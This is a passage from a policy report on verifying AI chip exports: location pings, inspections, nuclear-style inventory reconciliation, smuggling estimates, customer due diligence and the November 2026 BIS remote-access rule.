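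An unusually fast connection can still make a chip look closer than it is if the checker has assumed ordinary internet speeds. Assuming the fastest physically possible speed avoids this but widens the circle in which the chip could be, so the checker needs more landmark servers, especially near borders that smugglers are likely to cross. An attacker could also falsify the timing by taking control of a landmark server. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of by a secret key, which could be stolen. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

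Many chips will also fail to respond to a ping for ordinary reasons, such as being in a crate or a warehouse. Smugglers can therefore divert a chip between export and installation without a ping revealing it. A registry that records when each chip is due to enter service would help. If a chip was due in May and has not responded by July, someone should ask where it is.

### Which checks are worth the money

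The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It sorts location checks into physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

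The study judges each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. Interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said that every other method falls short on security, and that some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with *Near-Term Verification Methods*, which rates random returns as highly effective. CSET's "mail-in inspections" appear to be much the same idea. Returns do have a security problem, because the inspector sees only what arrives in the box, not the data center. But the problem is smaller if embassy staff can power up the chip and test its key, so it seems too early to drop returns altogether. The two studies are closer on video, which both describe as easier to fake than a visit.

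The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result is unlikely to depend on one doubtful price or smuggling rate, although all the scenarios share the model's assumptions. It also makes sense, because a landmark server can check a networked chip every day, while an inspector has to travel to it. CSET expects pings' advantage to grow as companies deploy more chips. It recommends using pings as the main system and physical inspections to investigate the leads.

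CSET is still cautious about location checks. It describes their cost as "feasible but non-trivial", and expects them to help by generating leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable". The study says that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention. This criticism is fair, because much of the public argument has been about whether companies can build a ping system, but even a system that works perfectly on cooperative customers might miss a well-funded smuggler.

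CSET therefore wants BIS to let companies choose their own method at first, provided it meets all four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could either require the best method or leave the choice open.

The CSET study is firmer about who should be responsible for reporting misplaced chips. It would give the job to one body, which would know every chip's intended location and keep checking it no matter how many times the chip was sold. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If the duty to report moved with each sale, a smuggler who bought chips openly would become responsible for reporting them. Belfield's chain of custody could operate alongside this arrangement, with the latest recorded holder liable for the chip and the central body tracking where it should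 be.

CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Near-Term Verification Methods* would leave this to manufacturers, and Nvidia runs the servers for its own system. CSET has the better argument, since a manufacturer that flags a customer for smuggling may lose that customer.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some kind of check compulsory. As introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips have security mechanisms "that implement location verification". According to PRIA, a service that summarizes bills, the House version as introduced would also have let Commerce keep a record, effectively a chip registry, of each covered chip's current location and end user, and require license holders to supply the information.

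The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version in March 2026. It gives Commerce a one-year deadline and requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a country of concern. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". An amendment offered to the House defense bill in June (US House of Representatives, 2026) kept the deadline and the focus on diversion. As worded, the requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would cover chips already installed abroad only if they moved again, and it would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

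In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) worries about the word "periodic". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide violations first, and the sampling formula then no longer describes the owner's chances of being caught. The Act's text doesn't forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them in its rules. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, but notes that this is only a maximum.

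On December 8, 2026, House Republicans released the final text of the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026), and as of December 9 Congress was on track to pass the package within days. All three bills gained support after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says the Chip Security Act would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It also quotes a former White House official as saying that another of the three bills, on chipmaking equipment, was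 softened on its way into the package. The March wording of the Chip Security Act is therefore a guide to the tracking rules but may not match them exactly. If the defense bill becomes law in December with the one-year deadline intact, the tracking requirement should take effect by the end of 2027.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that chip tracking is feasible, but Bill Foster said in an interview published by MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia had privately told him it could implement it. Foster's account is unconfirmed, and as a cosponsor of the Act he has an interest in whether tracking is feasible. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the magazine pointed out that the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said in public.

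The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia may well be able to add a location check to its chips even though nobody has yet tested one on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it. But the association's objection looks weak against the committee's version, which Commerce could satisfy by sending auditors to count chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster wants to go further, with a bill planned for next year that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect.

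Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues more broadly that tracking would be unworkable at scale, create new targets for hackers and burden honest companies while smugglers evaded it. He says that anyone could route location pings through a proxy network. That would defeat a system that relied on a chip's internet address, but not one that timed the chip's replies, because a detour slows the reply and so cannot make a distant chip look close. The hacking risk is more serious, and it applies to any chip registry. Smugglers do have more reason than honest firms to evade the checks, but CSET counts making evasion costly as one of the checks' main benefits.

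Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In either case, the chip would respond to a ping the same way, and an inspector would find the same serial number in the same rack.

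## Balancing the accounts of chips made, sold and held

Inspections and pings test one chip at a time, but a checker can also test a whole set of accounts by arithmetic. If a company started the year with a known number of chips and has recorded every purchase, sale and loss since, the checker can calculate how many it should have now and compare that with a physical count. Reconciliation means comparing independent records in this way and explaining every difference. Nuclear inspectors have used it on uranium and plutonium for decades, and AI proposals borrow from their methods.

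### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A state under IAEA safeguards must run its own national system of accounts, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains. The state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", drawn so that operators can measure whatever crosses the boundary. It then sends the agency three types of report, for which the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) provides the forms:

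- An inventory change report records receipts, shipments and other changes. Under the standard agreement, it is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes happened.
- A physical inventory listing itemizes what staff found when they stopped and counted. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, gives its contents as the type, quantity, location and form of the material, plus any changes since the last report.
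- A material balance report compares the count with the books. It is due, with the listing attached, within 30 days of the count.

The comparison produces a figure called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy gives the formula in a glossary entry based on IAEA documents:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the "book inventory", the amount that should be there according to the records.

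If a site handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement has a small error. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, so ten times that amount could disappear within the measurement error.

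### The same sum for chips

For chips, the formula becomes:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements

Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 40,000, ships 15,000 to other owners and scraps 2,000. It should end the year with 123,000. Inspectors count 121,800, so 1,200 are unaccounted for. That is only 1 percent of the stock, but 1,200 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a little over three months.

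Inspectors should start by comparing serial numbers, because totals can hide a lot. A gap of 1,200 might mean 1,200 missing chips, or 1,500 missing chips and 300 that nobody had entered. Two errors of the same size would produce no gap at all. Suppose that in this case no unlisted chips turn up, so 1,200 entries have no chip to match them. The explanations might look like this:

| Cause | Chips | What went wrong in the accounts | Record that settles it |
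|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | 640 | The company booked a purchase on the invoice date, but the servers arrived after the count | Freight papers and the later delivery receipt |
| Under repair | 310 | The chips left the building but stayed on the site's list | The repair shop's intake log |
| Entered twice | 96 | After a board swap, staff added the new chips and forgot to remove the old ones | The manufacturer's log of returned boards |
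| Scrapped | 88 | The recycler's certificate had not reached the accounts office | The certificate |
| Unexplained | 66 | | |

Outside parties keep all the records in the last column except the delivery receipt. If a company sold 310 chips to a smuggler and claimed they were under repair, the repair shop would have no record of them.

The remaining 66 chips would need almost five years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so they hardly matter on their own. But the checker should keep a running total and look more closely at any company that is 66 chips short every year. A shortfall caused by late paperwork tends to disappear the next year, when the chips in transit and the certificates arrive, but stolen chips don't reappear in the count.

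### Outside records that narrow the gap

The same sum works for a whole country or the whole world. If every company's accounts are added together, sales between companies cancel out, because one company's shipment is another's receipt. This leaves factory output on one side and chips held, scrapped or missing on the other, so factory output is the most important figure to get right.

Even a careful public estimate can fail this test by accident. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), its database of chip owners did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent. The correction made the ownership figures consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate of sales.

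Comparing sales with data-center records can reveal larger gaps. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a site. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. The company denies wrongdoing, but the US government blacklisted it in November 2026.

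Customs data cover entire countries, but they are much less precise. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might the way countries record trade. Importing countries often credit goods to the country that made them, while exporting countries may list only the first stop, such as Hong Kong. The $3.2 billion gap is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot be converted directly into a number of smuggled chips.

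The customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, but that category includes both laptops and AI servers. And customs records depend on shippers declaring their goods honestly. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips, which the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

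Serial numbers can connect records that were not designed to be compared. In November 2026, Reuters reported that companies linked to the businesswoman Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed, had raised financing against AI servers in China. Central-bank records listed up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, many of them at one Shanghai data center. The records did not show whether the chips were banned or how they had entered the country (The Korea Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, 2026).

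Days later, Bloomberg reported that the same data center had a Gigabyte system with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, which the news agency had identified from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte checked its sales files and found that it had shipped the machine to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the server got to China. A registry that routinely compared such serial numbers with sales records could have flagged the server much earlier, but only if it had access to the Chinese documents, which a smuggler's customers have no reason to share.

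### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one important way, because they are discrete objects with serial numbers. A chip registry therefore resembles the accounts for sealed fuel assemblies. The recorded and counted totals should match exactly, since measurement error cannot explain a missing chip.

Trade is harder to account for. Nuclear material mostly moves between a small number of licensed sites, but an AI chip may be sold several times before anyone turns it on, and the seller's and buyer's records may disagree at each sale.

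The stock of chips also grows so fast that accounts soon go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chips from the latest 12 months make up about 60 percent of the computing power ever sold, and chips from the latest quarter about 20 percent. An annual balance could therefore miss more than half of the world's AI computing power by the time the next one was due. Plutonium accounts stay accurate much longer, since the main isotope used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

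Many public estimates use H100-equivalents, which are useful for comparing computing power but poor for finding lost chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips before April 2025, equal to only about 224,000 H100s. The article adds that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained AI models. A balance should count whole chips of each model first and convert them to H100-equivalents afterwards.

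Krawec proposes a chip version of the physical inventory listing, called a Hardware Inventory Report, in which companies would confidentially list the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in each data center. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central authority with the power to demand the reports. That is true of an international system, but a national one looks much easier, since BIS already requires inventory logs from the data centers it approves in advance.

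### Iraq and the limits of consistent accounts

Accounts can balance and still leave out a weapons program. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it was supposed to be. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also built a large secret uranium enrichment program using undeclared material and equipment. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

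The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept on top of their safeguards agreements. It requires them to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, related research, all the buildings on a nuclear site, factories that make centrifuge parts and exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a site, usually with a day's notice, and take swabs to look for traces of secret work. The protocol allows the agency to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, whereas without it the agency normally draws that conclusion only about the material the state declared.

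The AI equivalent would be tracking what a hidden data center needs besides chips, such as networking equipment, electrical transformers and cooling systems. These are weaker clues than centrifuge parts, because ordinary businesses buy them too. Krawec is more optimistic about copying another of the IAEA's tools, a database of news, company announcements, trade data and other public information that analysts compare with what states declare. An independent group could build one for AI without anyone's permission.

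### Estimates of smuggled chips

Without a global registry, nobody can calculate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China by subtracting the number of chips counted from the total on record, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, probably Epoch AI's. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the three main estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

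| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS combined this kind of evidence with press reports in a model and summarized the result as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024.

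Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first starts from the roughly 157,000 chips that, according to indictments and news reports, went missing on the way to their buyers. It lowers that count to allow for possible errors in the allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gives about 700,000.

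The weakest input is the detection rate. Epoch AI's median assumption is that about 25 percent of diverted computing power has been detected, but its range starts at 10 percent and ends at either 60 or 80 percent, because the report gives two different upper limits. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for chip smuggling. Two cases, Megaspeed and the one involving Super Micro employees, account for more than four-fifths of the alleged chips, and neither has been proven in court.

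The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk built its total on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's vendor calculation follows the CNAS method. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, instead traced individual chips through Chinese government records and trade data. It covered only six months of records and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

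Smugglers have very likely moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the exact number is unknown. An error in a global balance could be larger than the total smuggled. Epoch AI once added a million H100-equivalents to its world total by mistake, which is more than its central estimate of everything smuggled.

### Proposals for a full set of accounts

Several proposals would provide some of the records needed to balance these accounts. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. This would record the flows of controlled chips without a treaty, but someone would still have to count the chips held. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Global Compute Supply Registry" as part of a system for pausing large training runs, combined with chain-of-custody records, customer checks and the tracking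 of key materials.

The most detailed terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Any group of connected or co-located chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the usual half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold.

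The treaty has a source for every term in the balance:

| Term | What the draft treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | Within 120 days, each country finds its covered clusters, moves them into declared facilities and submits a register of chip types, quantities, locations, connections and, where available, serial numbers |
| Receipts and shipments | At least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which the coalition's technical body must approve and inspectors may watch |
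| Retirements | A destruction certificate; until then, a broken chip counts as a working one |
| Closing stock | An updated register at least every 90 days, open to inspection |

These rules would remove most of the innocent gaps in the earlier example. Inspectors would know about the 640 chips in transit before they left, and the 88 scrapped chips would stay in the records until someone certified their destruction. The rule on broken chips would also make it much harder to pass off a working chip as scrap.

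The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses, and some look impractical. The 120-day deadline is very tight. Scher and Thiergart allowed up to a year for a registry alone, while the treaty would give countries a third of that time to move the chips as well. The transfer rule also has no minimum size. If it covers chips sent for repair, the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier would mean about 90,000 approvals a year for 20 million chips, or roughly 250 a day. A standing approval for repairs, with a report afterwards, would be more workable.

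The opening register is a more serious problem, because a country that left out a cluster on the first day could submit balanced accounts from then on. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this with intelligence gathering, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party can demand access to a suspicious site. They expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large data centers are. For smaller ones, the treaty relies more on each country's own authorities, with international oversight, even though those authorities might be the ones hiding the chips.

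## Records that exporters, data centers and cloud providers keep on customers

A company that owns 2,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, can rent them over the internet to a customer in China without moving or selling any of them. Hoefer's objection to location tracking suggests that neither an inspection nor a location ping would reveal a problem, and that an annual balance would still add up.

The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a Johor data center on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Earlier, the export controls of October 2022 stopped the Chinese company iFlytek from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could still rent them through third parties, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*.

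To find such arrangements, a checker needs records about customers as well as chips. A customer check establishes who a buyer or cloud customer is, who owns it, and what it will do with the chips. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. AI chips require several of these checks along the supply chain. The chipmaker or server maker checks the data center, the data center checks the cloud companies it hosts, and the cloud companies check their own customers. Each firm may know its own customer well but not know who that customer supplies.

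### One customer, checked step by step

Suppose a Singapore company asks to rent 500 H100s from an operator in Malaysia. Most of the documents in this hypothetical example come from the stronger check that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes for high-risk customers.

The operator first collects the customer's full legal name, registration number and address, and the names of its directors, top executives and large shareholders. It should get these from Singapore's business registry where it can, because a customer can forge its own documents.

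The operator also needs to know the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. The Singapore firm might belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which in turn belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. Exporters' ordinary checks mostly cover a customer's name, address, incorporation date, finances and declared affiliations, so an exporter might learn of the Shenzhen group only if the customer mentioned it. The operator needs to know the beneficial owners too, the people who ultimately own or control the company. If a Chinese investor owned the Singapore firm directly, a test based on the parent's headquarters might miss the connection, because a person has no headquarters.

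The customer then declares what it will run and where, and certifies that the work has no military use. The operator searches US lists of restricted companies and checks the declared use against business filings and annual reports. For example, a firm with six employees and no known product should have to explain why it wants 500 H100s.

Searching the lists by name can miss a restricted company's subsidiaries, which often have different names. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to extend its restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed companies, but it has suspended that rule through January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

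The operator files all of this with dates and sources. US export rules generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years. As with a chip registry, the operator should add new answers without deleting old ones.

The last step is to check again when a customer changes owners, switches to different work or asks for more chips. This step is probably the easiest to neglect. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes its stronger check as a good screen before a sale but not a way to monitor customers afterwards. The operator therefore needs a contract that requires customers to report changes of ownership, and should repeat the search whenever a customer expands.

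### The November 2026 rule

These checks gained much more legal weight on November 19, 2026, when a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a license to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case.

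"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (the 16,000 used earlier was rounded), so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. If the chips are faster, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) offered case-by-case review for sales to China of some chips below 21,000 TPP. About 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold.

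At half of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about five months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than four years for one of 10^26, so most attempts to train a frontier model at a single site would exceed the threshold. But TPP measures capacity, not how much computation a customer performs. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold but can perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 20 times as much as a customer far above the threshold can perform by renting 2,000 for a week.

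The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 400 H100s each would count as one site with 800 if they were linked. Unlinked sites are a weak point, because a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies without any of them crossing the threshold. Chips split this way are awkward to use for training, which needs them to work closely together, but much easier to use for running a finished model.

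The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive. If a data center bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later starts renting more than 760 H100s to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The same applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

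BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 1,000 H100s for recommendations without triggering the requirement, but it would need a licensed data center to train a chatbot on the same machines. Whether the requirement applies depends on the customer's declared use, which the customer can change quickly. An operator that wants to confirm that use will need records of the jobs the customer runs.

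The rule requires exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places. This due diligence covers more than the license requirement does. For example, if a Chinese fund owns 15 percent of a Singapore company, the company's headquarters is still in Singapore, but the data center operator has to find out about the stake.

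Customer records can also become evidence of a company's "knowledge". BIS guidance requires companies to ask questions when they see warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. It also forbids them to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing their plans. A company that asked sensible questions and filed the answers has a defense if the customer lied. But it will find it hard to claim it didn't know about a customer's Chinese ownership if its files include a chart tracing that ownership to Shenzhen.

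### What an operator needs to know

The rule's terms imply a set of working records, most of which go out of date for a different reason:

| Question | Records that help to answer it | What makes them out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Does the customer count as Chinese, or as based in another listed place? | Registry extracts and an ownership chart up to the ultimate parent | A merger, a share sale or a new headquarters |
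| Who is behind a reseller? | The reseller's customer list, or a contract that obliges it to check and disclose | Every new customer of the reseller |
| How much capacity can these customers use? | Contracts and allocation records, with the number and model of chips | An expansion or a hardware upgrade |
| Do several sites count together? | Network plans and records of shared storage and workloads | New connections between sites |
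| Does the recommender exemption apply? | The declared use and evidence to support it | A change of workload |
| Did the service start before the rule? | Dated contracts and first-use records | |

Suppose the operator in Malaysia has two linked sites, one renting 500 H100s to the Singapore company with the Shenzhen parent and the other renting the same company 200 more. The total is about 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold. In June, a Chinese group buys another of the operator's customers, a Thai firm that rents 150 H100s. The purchase raises the total to about 13.4 million TPP, although the operator has installed no chips and signed no contracts. The operator will notice the change only if it repeats its ownership checks.

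This sum assumes that the operator must combine the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to computing power for "companies" with headquarters in the listed places. A client alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), instead refers to computing power for "an entity". If each customer had its own allowance, the operator in the example would be well within the limit. The safe course is to record a total for each customer and a combined total, and to act on the combined one until BIS settles the point. Morrison Foerster lists aggregation among the issues that companies should raise in comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

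### US buyers in five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement doesn't apply if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. The report gives BIS a record when there is no license file, as with chips sent to an American cloud company's new data center in Johor.

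Here too, the outcome depends on an ownership record, and the obvious tactic for a smuggler is to pose as the local branch of an American company. The exporter should confirm the relationship directly with the American parent. Genuine American buyers are still subject to the rule on remote access, which applies wherever the data center is. They can import the chips without a license, but they need one to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

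BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. Within days of the rule's release, Malaysia advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports. The list is easy to apply, but it won't help an operator recognize a new company set up by the people behind a listed one.

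### Earlier attempts to bring in the cloud

For most of the cloud industry's history, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's alert. Foreign customers who used a computer remotely received no hardware, so there was no export to license.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the proposal. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers could keep records for regulators, because they already know who rents their machines and how much each customer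 uses. Providers need much of that information for billing.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with some limits on cloud access. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, one provision required a certification to BIS before the first shipment if the chips totaled more than 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Industry and allied governments objected, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

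The U.S. House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The revised bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access itself.

The November rule instead attaches a condition to the chips. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so a Chinese company renting computing from a data center in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule. The bill would help close that gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to bring some foreign use of US-hosted computing under export controls, which would require more customer checks. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns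 that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

To qualify for case-by-case review under BIS's January 2026 rule, a company exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that it has customer-check and remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### Proposals for stronger checks

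*Near-Term Verification Methods*, which predates the November rule, proposes four measures. It rates one low in effectiveness and the other three medium, where "medium" means that a sophisticated cheater could get around the measure.

The first is the stronger customer check described above. Exporters would use commercial platforms that search corporate filings for hidden owners, then upload a signed form to BIS. These checks depend on the quality of the platforms' data, so the paper suggests BIS may eventually need to accredit the platforms.

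The second is an audit of those checks. BIS would set a trigger, such as a certain number of chips sold to one customer within 12 months, and exporters would submit a standard report on each customer who reached it. Software would compare the reports with export licenses and shipping records, and flag any large customer with no report. This comparison is the most valuable part of the proposal, because an exporter could otherwise avoid scrutiny by not reporting a customer. As a precedent, chip factories already send BIS quarterly reports on some of the companies whose chips they make.

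The third measure, which the paper rates low, compares a customer's declared use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips would stand out, but a front company could pass by describing itself as an AI developer, and a well-funded cheater could buy a real AI developer.

Under the last proposal, cloud providers would report twice a year how much computing each large customer had used, in FLOP, calculated from allocation logs and checked against bills. The November rule limits capacity rather than total use, so these totals would not show whether a customer had exceeded the limit. BIS would also need the largest number of chips that each customer could use at one time, which providers could take from the same logs.

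The paper adds that cloud providers would probably need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. This would let them detect a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of three companies under three different names, but only if the companies shared the identity of the customer's ultimate parent as well as the usage figures.

### Cost, legal uncertainty and privacy

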